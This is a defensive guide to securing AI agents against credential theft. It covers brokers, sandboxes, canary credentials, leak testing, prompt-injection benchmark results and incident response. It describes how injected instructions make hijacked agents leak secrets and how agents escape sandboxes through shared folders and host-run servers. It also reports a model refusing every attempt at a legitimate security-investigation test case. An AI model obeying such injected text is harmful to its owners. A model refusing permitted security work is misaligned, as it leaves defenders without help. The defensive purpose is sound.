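Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's hosted agent service moved to this kind of design. The agent's code and credentials originally shared one container, so an injected instruction only had to get Claude to read its own environment to reach the credentials. Anthropic considered narrower tokens but decided not to rely on them, because that would mean guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with one. It now keeps the tokens for MCP tools in a vault, and a proxy fetches them when the agent calls a tool.

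While setting up the sandbox, the service uses an access token to copy the code repository and connects the token to the local copy. Anthropic writes that the agent never handles this token but doesn't explain where the token is stored. The vault is better documented. Pluto Security tested the service from outside and also found that vault credentials stay out of the sandbox.

### What a hijacked agent can do without seeing a credential

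A broker adds the real credential to any permitted request, including one that an attacker caused. An injected instruction can therefore still make an agent send email if the agent has permission to do so. Keeping the credential from the agent only stops the attacker from using the account elsewhere, or after the agent has stopped.

Data can also leave through services the agent is allowed to use. Gondolin's documentation advises owners to assume that an allowed service may receive anything the agent can read. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* makes the same point about every domain on an agent's allowlist.

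GitHub reduces this risk by delaying all changes until the agent has finished. During the job, the agent can read from GitHub but can only propose comments or pull requests. A separate program then discards any type of change the owner hasn't allowed, enforces a limit (say, three pull requests), and removes secrets and unwanted links from the text. This works for a job with a definite end, but it suits a personal assistant less well because the user may expect immediate replies.

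The credential can also come back in a service's answer. Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works* demonstrates a broker with a website that repeats whatever it receives. The site returned the placeholder when the broker wasn't used, and the real credential when the broker had replaced the placeholder. Infisical uses the test to show that the replacement works, but an agent that can read such an answer has the secret. An owner can prevent this leak by tying each credential to the one service that needs it, though that service may still repeat the credential in an error message. Varlock, another broker, replaces repeated secrets with the placeholder before the answer reaches the agent. Like other redaction, this may miss a secret returned in a different form.

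Brokers are attractive targets because they hold many credentials at once. In March 2026, attackers put a credential stealer into some releases of LiteLLM, a widely used program that passes requests to model providers and holds the keys for them. Hartman relays an estimate that the wider campaign took more than 300 GB of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. A broker's owner should run it on a separate machine or under a separate account, install few other programs there, and review its updates at least as carefully as a plugin's.

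Hartman also splits the work between two services. One approves requests but never handles credentials, and the other holds the credentials but can't approve anything. An attacker who breaks into the approving service still can't copy the credentials.

None of this helps if the agent can bypass the broker, for example by finding an old copy of a key in a settings file and connecting to the service directly. The inventory and clean-up described earlier therefore have to come first, and something outside the agent has to block direct connections.

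### Sandboxes, virtual machines and outbound limits

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* compares several kinds of isolation. The lightest uses operating system features to restrict a program to certain folders and internet domains. It is easy to set up and barely slows the program down. Containers give the program its own view of files and processes, and how well they isolate it depends heavily on their settings. Both share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a serious flaw there could let malicious code escape.

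A virtual machine has its own kernel, so malicious code would also need a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, can start one in under an eighth of a second.

An outbound limit is a rule enforced outside the agent that allows connections only to listed services. It should cover every program in the sandbox, not only the browser tool.

| Measure | Injected instructions | Malicious extensions | Exposed endpoints |
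|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or container | Keeps the agent away from secrets outside it | Does the same, if the extension runs inside | Doesn't close the endpoint, but can confine an intruder |
| Virtual machine | Does the same, with a stronger barrier | Does the same, if the extension runs inside | Doesn't close the endpoint, but confines an intruder more reliably |
| Outbound limits | Close most exits, but not the allowed services | Do the same | Hardly help, because the intruder reads the data over an incoming connection |

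No measure in the table protects a credential stored in the sandbox from a program running in the same sandbox. TRM Labs, which built its own broker, assumes that any sandbox will eventually fail, so it keeps credentials outside the sandbox.

Some parts of an agent may run outside the sandbox without the owner realising it. Docker runs an agent's code in a virtual machine, but MCP servers that the user registers on the same computer run on the host, with the host's permissions. A malicious server could therefore read the user's files despite the virtual machine.

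A hijacked agent could also escape through a shared folder. By default, an agent in a Docker sandbox can directly change the developer's project folder, including any build files, editor settings and scripts that the developer's computer runs later. If a hijacked agent changes one of these, its code could run outside the virtual machine. It is safer for the agent to work on a private copy and for the developer to review the changes before bringing them back. Some of these scripts are in Git's own folder and don't appear in the usual list of changes, so the developer has to check them separately.

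Limits on outbound connections are often missing or loose by default. Anthropic's hosted agents start with unrestricted internet access, according to Pluto Security. So do agents in Deno's sandbox, although it has a broker. Docker blocks connections by default but allows some very broad groups of domains, including many Google services unrelated to AI. A limit is also less reliable if the proxy never decrypts the traffic, because it has to rely on the destination name that the program gives it.

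### Microsoft's minimum for OpenClaw

Microsoft advises most organisations not to deploy OpenClaw at all. For those that want to evaluate it anyway, its February guidance sets a minimum:

- Run it in a dedicated virtual machine or on a separate computer that nobody uses for daily work.
- Create accounts, tokens and data only for the agent, keep sensitive data out, and replace the credentials regularly.
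- Check the agent's saved instructions for unexpected rules and newly trusted sources.
- Back up the agent's working files so that a rebuild is quick.
- Reinstall regularly, and rebuild immediately if the agent behaves strangely.

Microsoft also recommends short-lived tokens and outbound limits, but its minimum set-up doesn't include a broker, so the agent still holds working credentials. The protection comes mostly from giving the agent accounts with little worth stealing. That makes the set-up practical for one person with a spare computer, but it rules out much of what people want from a personal agent, such as help with their real mailbox.

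*Microsoft's Windows platform security for AI agents (2026)*, published in June, announces Windows features for containing agents. Developers specify what an agent may access, and Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) enforces those limits. The early preview offers two levels of isolation. Process isolation restricts the files and internet domains that a single program can reach, which suits code an agent has just written. Session isolation runs the agent under its own user account, separate from the owner's desktop and clipboard.

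A separate account directly addresses ambient authority, although the owner can still give that account too much access. Microsoft planned to add stronger isolation later using small virtual machines, citing research showing that models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. OpenClaw's gateway can already run on Windows inside MXC, so users don't necessarily need a second computer to separate it from their own files. Microsoft's announcement describes the design but gives no results from attacks on it.

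### What the stronger methods cost

VentureBeat describes an isolated test installation of OpenClaw that runs in temporary containers at the hosting company Cloudflare, takes an afternoon to set up and costs about $7 to $10 a month. The article recommends using only throwaway accounts for the first 30 days. Moving real accounts behind a broker takes longer, because the owner has to work out which addresses each tool contacts and which of those addresses need a credential.

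Some tools stop working behind a broker. If the broker decrypts traffic, every program in the sandbox must trust the broker's certificate. Some programs ignore the usual proxy settings and try to connect directly, so the outbound limit blocks them until the owner redirects their traffic. A tool may also fail to start because the placeholder doesn't look like a real key. Or it may put its key in the body of a request, where the broker doesn't check for it. Docker has an experimental feature for these last two cases.

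Stronger isolation can also slow the agent down. gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a container and the host's kernel, barely slows pure calculation. But programs that constantly open and close files may run 10 to 200 times slower, according to Anthropic's guide. Building a large software project can involve opening and closing many files.

Many services offer only long-lived keys. For a web service, a broker solves most of the problem, because the key never reaches the agent and the service doesn't need to change. Without a broker, the owner can give the agent a key and schedule it to be cancelled when the job ends. Hartman considers this the weakest option, because the key stays valid if the cancellation fails.

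Database and SSH credentials are harder to keep from the agent, because many brokers replace placeholders only in web traffic. The owner can put the credential in a small tool outside the sandbox that runs only a few fixed requests, such as "look up order 1043". For SSH, Docker can forward signature requests to a program on the host that holds the private key. The agent can't copy the key, but a hijacked agent can still request signatures and use them to log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules allow.

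A broker should refuse requests when its approval service or log is unavailable, so a fault in either can stop every agent in a company. Under time pressure, somebody will then be tempted to undo these protections by pasting a permanent key into a settings file. Hartman proposes an emergency procedure that needs two people and expires after 30 minutes, so that staff have a quick alternative.

### Choosing a set-up

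The table gives a reasonable target for three common cases. An owner who can't meet the full target should start with separate accounts and narrow permissions, which help even if the other measures fail.

| Decision | Personal agent | Coding agent | Company deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | A spare computer or virtual machine with no personal files | A new virtual machine or container for each job, with a private copy of the code | Managed virtual machines, separate for teams that don't trust each other |
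| How it gets access | Accounts made for the agent, with a broker for the model key and other web services | A broker holding a one-hour token for one repository | A broker that obtains short-lived tokens, with a separate identity for each agent |
| Where it can connect | The model provider, the chat service and the few services it uses | The model provider, the code host and the package registry | Approved services only, through a central proxy |
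| What needs a person | Messages to new recipients, purchases and new extensions | Merging code and publishing releases | Administrator actions, deletions and new permissions |
| If a service offers only long-lived keys | Put the key behind the broker, set a spending limit and replace it regularly | Keep the key in a tool outside the sandbox | Put the key behind the broker, or don't connect the service |
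| What a hijacked agent can still do | Read and misuse the agent's own accounts | Push bad code to a branch and leak the code it can read | Make any request that the rules allow |

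## Detecting a leak with planted credentials and responding to it

Even a careful setup may have a forgotten key in an old settings file or a service that repeats a secret in an error message. Owners can look for such leaks by planting canary credentials, which are fake credentials with unique markers. If one appears or is used anywhere other than where it was planted, there is a leak.

Before deployment, the owner can give the agent only fake credentials, which just have to look real, then run it and search its output for their markers. After deployment, the owner can leave canary credentials among the real ones and wait for somebody to try one. Each canary has to be a genuine key to an account with no rights or data, because the issuing service can report an attempt only if it recognises the key.

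### Testing the agent with fakes

An earlier section described how to test a single extension with fake credentials. Testing a whole agent takes more runs and a wider search:

1. Copy the agent's environment, with the same model, extensions and network rules. Leave out every real credential except a model provider key with a low spending limit.
2. Plant a different marker in each place listed in the credential inventory. If several files contain the same fake, a leak won't show which file it came from.
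3. Run ordinary tasks, such as fixing a database connection or summarising a project's settings.
4. Run hostile tasks, in which an email, issue or web page that the agent reads contains an instruction to reveal a credential. Any address in the instruction should belong to the owner.
5. Repeat every task in a fresh copy, because a model may leak in one run and not in the next. If a task leaks one time in ten, three runs will miss the leak 73 percent of the time, but 30 runs will miss it only about 4 percent of the time.
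6. Restart the agent and give it a harmless task, in case it saved a marker in its memory.
7. Search every output channel for every marker.

The last step is easy to do badly, because a credential may leak elsewhere even when the chat reply is clean. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) searched nine channels: the agent's replies, outbound messages, calls to a simulated Google Workspace, memory, the gateway log, configuration changes, workspace files, data sent to other programs through webhooks, and the output of scheduled jobs. The owner should also record network traffic from outside the sandbox, since a plugin can send data without using any of these channels. A plain text search will miss a marker whose form has changed.

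A marker in the agent's reply to its owner means the secret was in the context window, though this isn't a theft. A marker in an outbound message is more serious. In either case, the owner should fix the cause and rerun the whole test.

### SafeClawArena

Niu and colleagues built their search into SafeClawArena, a set of 406 attack tasks published in June 2026. Each task ran the real agent program in a new container with fake credentials. The team tested five models on each of three platforms, for a total of 15 configurations. The platforms were OpenClaw, Nvidia's NemoClaw, and SeClaw, a variant of OpenClaw with added protections.

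| Group of attacks | Tasks | What the attacker tries to do | Lowest and highest success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and plugins | 100 | Collect credentials or plant instructions through an extension | 18% to 77% |
| Saved state | 60 | Change memory or settings so that later sessions are unsafe | 10% to 80% |
| Data flow | 146 | Get credentials into messages, files, logs or outside services | 5% to 68% |
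| Indirect prompt injection | 100 | Make a document override the user's request | 17% to 73% |

The overall success rates ranged from 20 to 70 percent:

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

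Malicious plugins succeeded in every task on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model the agent used. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which can't load plugins that come with a skill.

Twenty-six of the 406 attacks can't work on SeClaw because it lacks the features they depend on. These are the 20 plugin tasks and six tasks that change settings SeClaw doesn't have. Based on the published rates, 283 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw and 89 on SeClaw, so the missing features explain at most 26 of the 194 prevented attacks, or about 13 percent. For Gemini 3 Flash, only 25 fewer attacks succeeded on SeClaw, so the missing features could account for the whole improvement.

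With SeClaw, successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through skills and plugins fell from 54 to 18, but those in the other three groups rose from 35 to 67, so the total only fell from 89 to 85. Niu and colleagues describe about 22 percent as a "security floor" for this model. The term is misleading because the attacks that succeed differ between platforms.

This may be partly because a protection can move a leak to another channel. SeClaw has the agent send notifications through a form with required fields. Niu and colleagues found that some models put the real credential in this form, although the same models had hidden it when writing free text on OpenClaw. Other protections ran but stopped few attacks. For example, SeClaw's checks on memory files lowered the success rate of the attacks they target by only about one percentage point.

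The headline rates don't measure credential theft directly. Most of the injection tasks test whether a document can change a decision or an action, such as turning a rejection into an acceptance. In some data-flow tasks, an honest user asks to see a project's settings and the agent shows them, including the passwords.

The rates also seem to leave out partial leaks. On OpenClaw, data-flow attacks against Opus 4.6 succeeded 8.2 percent of the time, but the model's average score on those tasks was 0.67, where 1 means nothing leaked. If the only leaks had been complete ones in 8.2 percent of tasks, the average would have been about 0.92.

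Another weakness is that every marker begins with "CANARY". A model may well recognize the markers as fake from that word, although Niu and colleagues write that an agent can't tell them from real credentials by their form. The model might then disclose them less readily than real credentials, or more readily, so the direction of the error is unclear. Owners who plant their own fake credentials should use each service's normal format.

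Newer models and OpenClaw 2.0 have come out since, so the rates don't describe current set-ups. The plugin result is the least likely to have changed with a new model, because that attack doesn't involve the model.

### What a clean test proves

If an agent leaks in a fixed share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in 100 trials is (1 − p)^100. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 percent. After 100 trials without a leak, the owner can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3 percent, but can't rule out a rate of 1 or 2 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of leak-free trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

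Even a low success rate helps an attacker who can keep trying. If 1 percent of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

| Clean trials in a row | Highest rate still plausible | Attacker's chance over 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

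*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5 percent, someone making 100 independent attempts would have about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

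Trials are rarely independent. An owner might write ten injected instructions and run each one ten times. If each wording either always works or never does, those 100 runs amount to only ten independent trials. Ten clean results are still consistent with about a quarter of all such wordings working. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports something close to this in tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now old models. For one kind of injected instruction, the success rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the wording.

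The 3 percent limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, so an attacker who adapts makes the calculation even less reliable. *Adaptive Adversaries* (July 2026) describes tests in which one model attacks another over several turns. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 7.9 percent of the time on average across all scenarios, the lowest rate of the three models tested. But when Opus had to protect a session secret, it leaked it in 30 of 60 runs, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one run, Opus refused a direct request for the password but later included it in an explanation.

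In SafeClawArena, Opus 4.6 leaked far less than GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw. The reversal suggests that owners shouldn't choose a model by its average score when one kind of leak would do most of the damage.

Adaptation matters for more recent models too. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, fixed tricks for disguising a request almost always failed, and most successful attacks adapted step by step. That study tested requests for harmful content rather than credential leaks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of a public injection competition up to August 2026, with private data among the targets.

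The owner should repeat the test after changing the model, the agent program or an extension, and write new hostile tasks each time.

### Leaving canaries among the real credentials

Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how a canary exposed a theft at the company, which makes monitoring software. In April 2025 an intruder exploited a faulty automated job on GitHub, copied secrets belonging to the company, and ran a tool to check which stolen keys worked. One of the keys was a canary for Amazon's cloud, and testing it alerted the security team within moments. Because the company had planted a different canary in each repository, the alert also showed where the intruder had got in. Grafana Labs reports that it contained the intrusion within minutes and found no access to its production systems.

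A canary credential raises an alarm only when somebody tries to use it, so copying it goes undetected. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the chance that a thief who tries one credential at random sets off the alarm. With m real credentials and k canaries, this is k/(m + k) multiplied by the share of attempts that the alarm system catches.

Suppose any use of a canary sets off the alarm, and an agent can reach five real credentials, as in the bug-fix job. A thief who tries one credential at random has a 17 percent chance of setting off the alarm if there is one canary, and a 50 percent chance if there are five. With five canaries, trying three credentials raises the chance to 92 percent. A program that tries every key it finds, as the intruder's tool did at Grafana Labs, will always set off the alarm.

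These chances fall sharply if the thief can tell which credentials are real, so a canary needs a plausible name and location. The best locations are where a thief would look, such as .env files, cloud configuration files and build settings. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* adds MCP server entries to the list. The owner should disable such a decoy entry for normal use, or the agent program may connect to it every time it starts.

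Canaries work especially well with a credential broker, because a thief who tries everything in the agent's environment then finds only placeholders and canaries.

The owner needs a private record of where each canary is and should test each one after planting it to check that the alert arrives. Grafana Labs advises keeping the old canary as evidence after a real alert and planting a new one.

Some alarms are false. Colleagues exploring a system may try a canary out of curiosity, as several did at Grafana Labs, and automatic secret scanners trigger canaries in public repositories. Tracebit, which sells canaries, warns that a company's own approved agents will eventually trigger one and calls those alerts noise. The alerts from agents are still worth investigating, because an agent that tries a key no task needs has either misunderstood its task or followed someone else's instructions.

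Canaries also don't detect a thief who uses only a real credential. Grafana Labs suffered another theft in May 2026, described below, in which thieves copied its repositories. The company learned of the copying when the thieves demanded money, and its published timeline includes no canary alert.

### Signs to watch in production

An owner therefore has to watch the agent's behaviour too. Microsoft lists searches that a security team can run on the past 30 days of activity. The table covers the signs most relevant to a stolen credential.

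| Sign | Ordinary explanation | What makes it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts a shell or a download tool | A coding agent does this all day | The new program opens credential files, installs packages or contacts an unfamiliar address |
| A program opens a new listening port | A developer is testing a web page | Nobody needs the program, or outsiders can reach the port |
| An outside app gets a new OAuth grant | Somebody connected a new tool | The publisher is unknown, the permissions are broad, or nobody remembers approving it |
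| Memory, instructions or schedules change | The agent saved a note or a reminder | There is a new standing rule, a newly trusted source, or a job that nobody requested |
| A skill appears on only one or two machines | Somebody is trying it out | Its name resembles that of an approved skill, or new shells and downloads follow |

Coding agents open shells routinely, so an alarm for every shell would be useless. The owner first needs to know the agent's normal activity over a week. A person with one agent can learn this without special software by saving a daily list of open ports, scheduled jobs and connected apps, along with copies of the memory files, and comparing these records with the previous day's. The records should be kept on another machine, where an intruder who controls the agent can't change them.

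CISA's *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories* (2026) also advises checking changes to automated build jobs in repositories, especially changes by accounts that look like bots.

### What to do after an alarm, in order

1. Isolate the host. Cut its network connections in both directions, using the hosting provider's control panel if it is a rented server, because an intruder may control the server's own firewall. This stops malicious code from sending anything more. Leave the machine running, since its memory may contain evidence that disappears at shutdown, and copy the memory, disk and logs before deleting anything.
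2. Revoke the credentials from a clean machine, meaning one that never ran the agent or the suspect extension. Isolation doesn't affect copies that the thief already has. Include every credential the agent could reach, even those with no sign of misuse. Creating a new key isn't enough, because some services keep accepting the old one until the owner cancels it. Create the agent's new credentials only when a rebuilt machine is ready for them.
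3. Check what each credential could reach or publish. The owner should look through each service's own records for copied data, new releases and changed code. Some credentials lead to others: OpenSourceMalware notes that a cloud role can open a store of further secrets. The owner has to revoke those as well and check them in the same way.
4. Remove lasting changes. Many are outside the infected machine, such as new OAuth grants, extra login keys and altered build jobs, so a rebuild won't remove them.
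5. Rebuild the host from trusted installation files. After malicious code has run, a list of known changes may be incomplete, so deleting only those changes isn't enough. The owner should read any saved memory and instruction files before restoring them.

The owner should also warn anyone who may have installed a malicious release or whose data the thief could read. A key that reached a public repository may remain in its forks.

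Step 2 should also include short-lived tokens. CircleCI's *Reminder* describes a malicious program that stole a temporary cloud credential during an automated build. An outsider then used the credential to get into the customer's cloud account.

Investigators can also infect their own machines. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) explains that ChainDrop's changes to coding tools' settings could run the worm as soon as a security engineer or a coding agent opened a copy of an infected repository. Suspect files are safer to read in a plain text viewer on an isolated machine. Owners who plan to use an AI assistant to investigate should test it beforehand, because *SecRespond* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at a test case about an npm worm.

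### When revoking a token sets off a trap

Tensorlake's worm deleted a user's home directory if they revoked a stolen token. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes the same trap in the earlier Mini Shai-Hulud, which checked every 60 seconds whether the token still worked. ChainDrop had a similar trap, but the attackers could change its instructions remotely, so nobody could know what it would do.

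Isolating a machine from the network temporarily disables the trap. Marinho explains that the trap reacts only when GitHub sends a response rejecting the token, and an isolated machine gets no response. Marinho still recommends removing the trap before revoking anything.

That order is safer if several machines may be infected, because a machine that nobody has isolated yet could hold a trap that runs when the same token is rejected. But the thief can keep using the token until it is revoked. For one agent on one server, it seems better to revoke the token from another machine as soon as the server is offline, provided the server stays offline until it is rebuilt. Reconnecting it earlier would set off the trap, because the token would be rejected.

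### How new keys end up with the thief

Replacing a key on an infected machine can make the owner feel safe while the theft continues:

1. A malicious skill reads the settings file and sends the old key to the thief.
2. The owner notices, creates a new key and pastes it into the same file.
3. The owner revokes the old key, and the thief's copy stops working.
4. The skill runs again, reads the file and sends the new key.

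A thief can also steal replacement credentials without malicious code on the machine if they still have another credential that can read the replacements. This probably happened to Trivy, a widely used security scanner, in March 2026. Its team disclosed an intrusion on 1 March and began replacing credentials. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the team did not revoke them all at once, and the replacement took a few days. The attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets. On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy that stole its users' credentials. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, confirms that the replacement was incomplete and left the attacker with access.

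Owners should therefore start with credentials that can read or create others, such as a login to a secret store, and revoke them together.

One missed credential can be enough for an attacker to get in after the others have been replaced. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that malicious code from Mini Shai-Hulud ran on the company's build machines on 11 May at 19:21 UTC, and that the company replaced the credentials it believed the worm had exposed. Sixty hours later, the thief used a credential the company had missed to make a first malicious change, and began copying repositories the same day. The missed credential was a token from an automated job that the company's team had first judged unaffected (Grafana Labs, 2026). The company did not confirm until late on 17 May that the last potentially exposed credential no longer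 worked.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

In this invented incident, a developer runs a coding agent on a rented server, with three canaries and the five credentials from the bug-fix job. The agent installs skill updates automatically.

| Time | What happens | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | A skill updates itself. The new version copies every credential it can find and sends them to a thief. | No alarm sounds, because nobody has tried a canary yet. |
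| 11:42 | The thief's program tries each key. A canary from the agent's settings file sends an alert to the developer's phone. | The alert includes the canary's location, so the developer knows which machine to isolate. |
| 11:50 | The developer confirms that no colleague, test or approved agent used the canary. | A short check rules out the common false alarms. |
| 11:55 | The developer blocks the server's traffic from the hosting provider's control panel and saves its disk and memory. | The skill can't send anything more, and the evidence survives. |
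| 12:10 | From a clean laptop, the developer revokes the code-hosting token, the private key, the provider key and the chat bot's token, then changes the database password and closes all open database sessions. | The code-hosting token goes first because it can change software that other people install. A session may stay open after a password change. |
| 12:45 | The developer tries each old credential, and every service rejects it. | A mistake in the revocation would show up here. |
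| 13:00 | The code host's records show that the thief copied 12 private repositories at 11:44 and added a login key to the account at 11:47. One repository contains an old cloud key. | The developer removes the added login key and revokes the cloud key, then checks the cloud account too. |
| 15:00 | On an isolated copy of the disk, the developer finds a scheduled job that reinstalls the skill and a new rule in the memory file. | Both would have survived if the developer had only deleted the skill. |
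| 16:30 | The developer builds a new server without the skill and restores an older workspace backup after reading it. | The old server never goes back online. |
| 17:30 | The developer plants new canaries and runs the leak test with fakes. | Another leak would expose only fakes. |
| 18:15 | The developer creates new credentials and puts them behind a broker, with a one-hour token for a single repository. | The agent no longer holds a permanent key to all the code. |

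The developer responded quickly, but the thief still copied the private repositories two minutes after the alert. Preventing that would have required revoking the token automatically, at the risk of setting off a trap like ChainDrop's. A token that expired after an hour would have helped more. The skill sent the credentials at 09:10, so the stolen token would have expired by 10:10, an hour and a half before the thief tried it.
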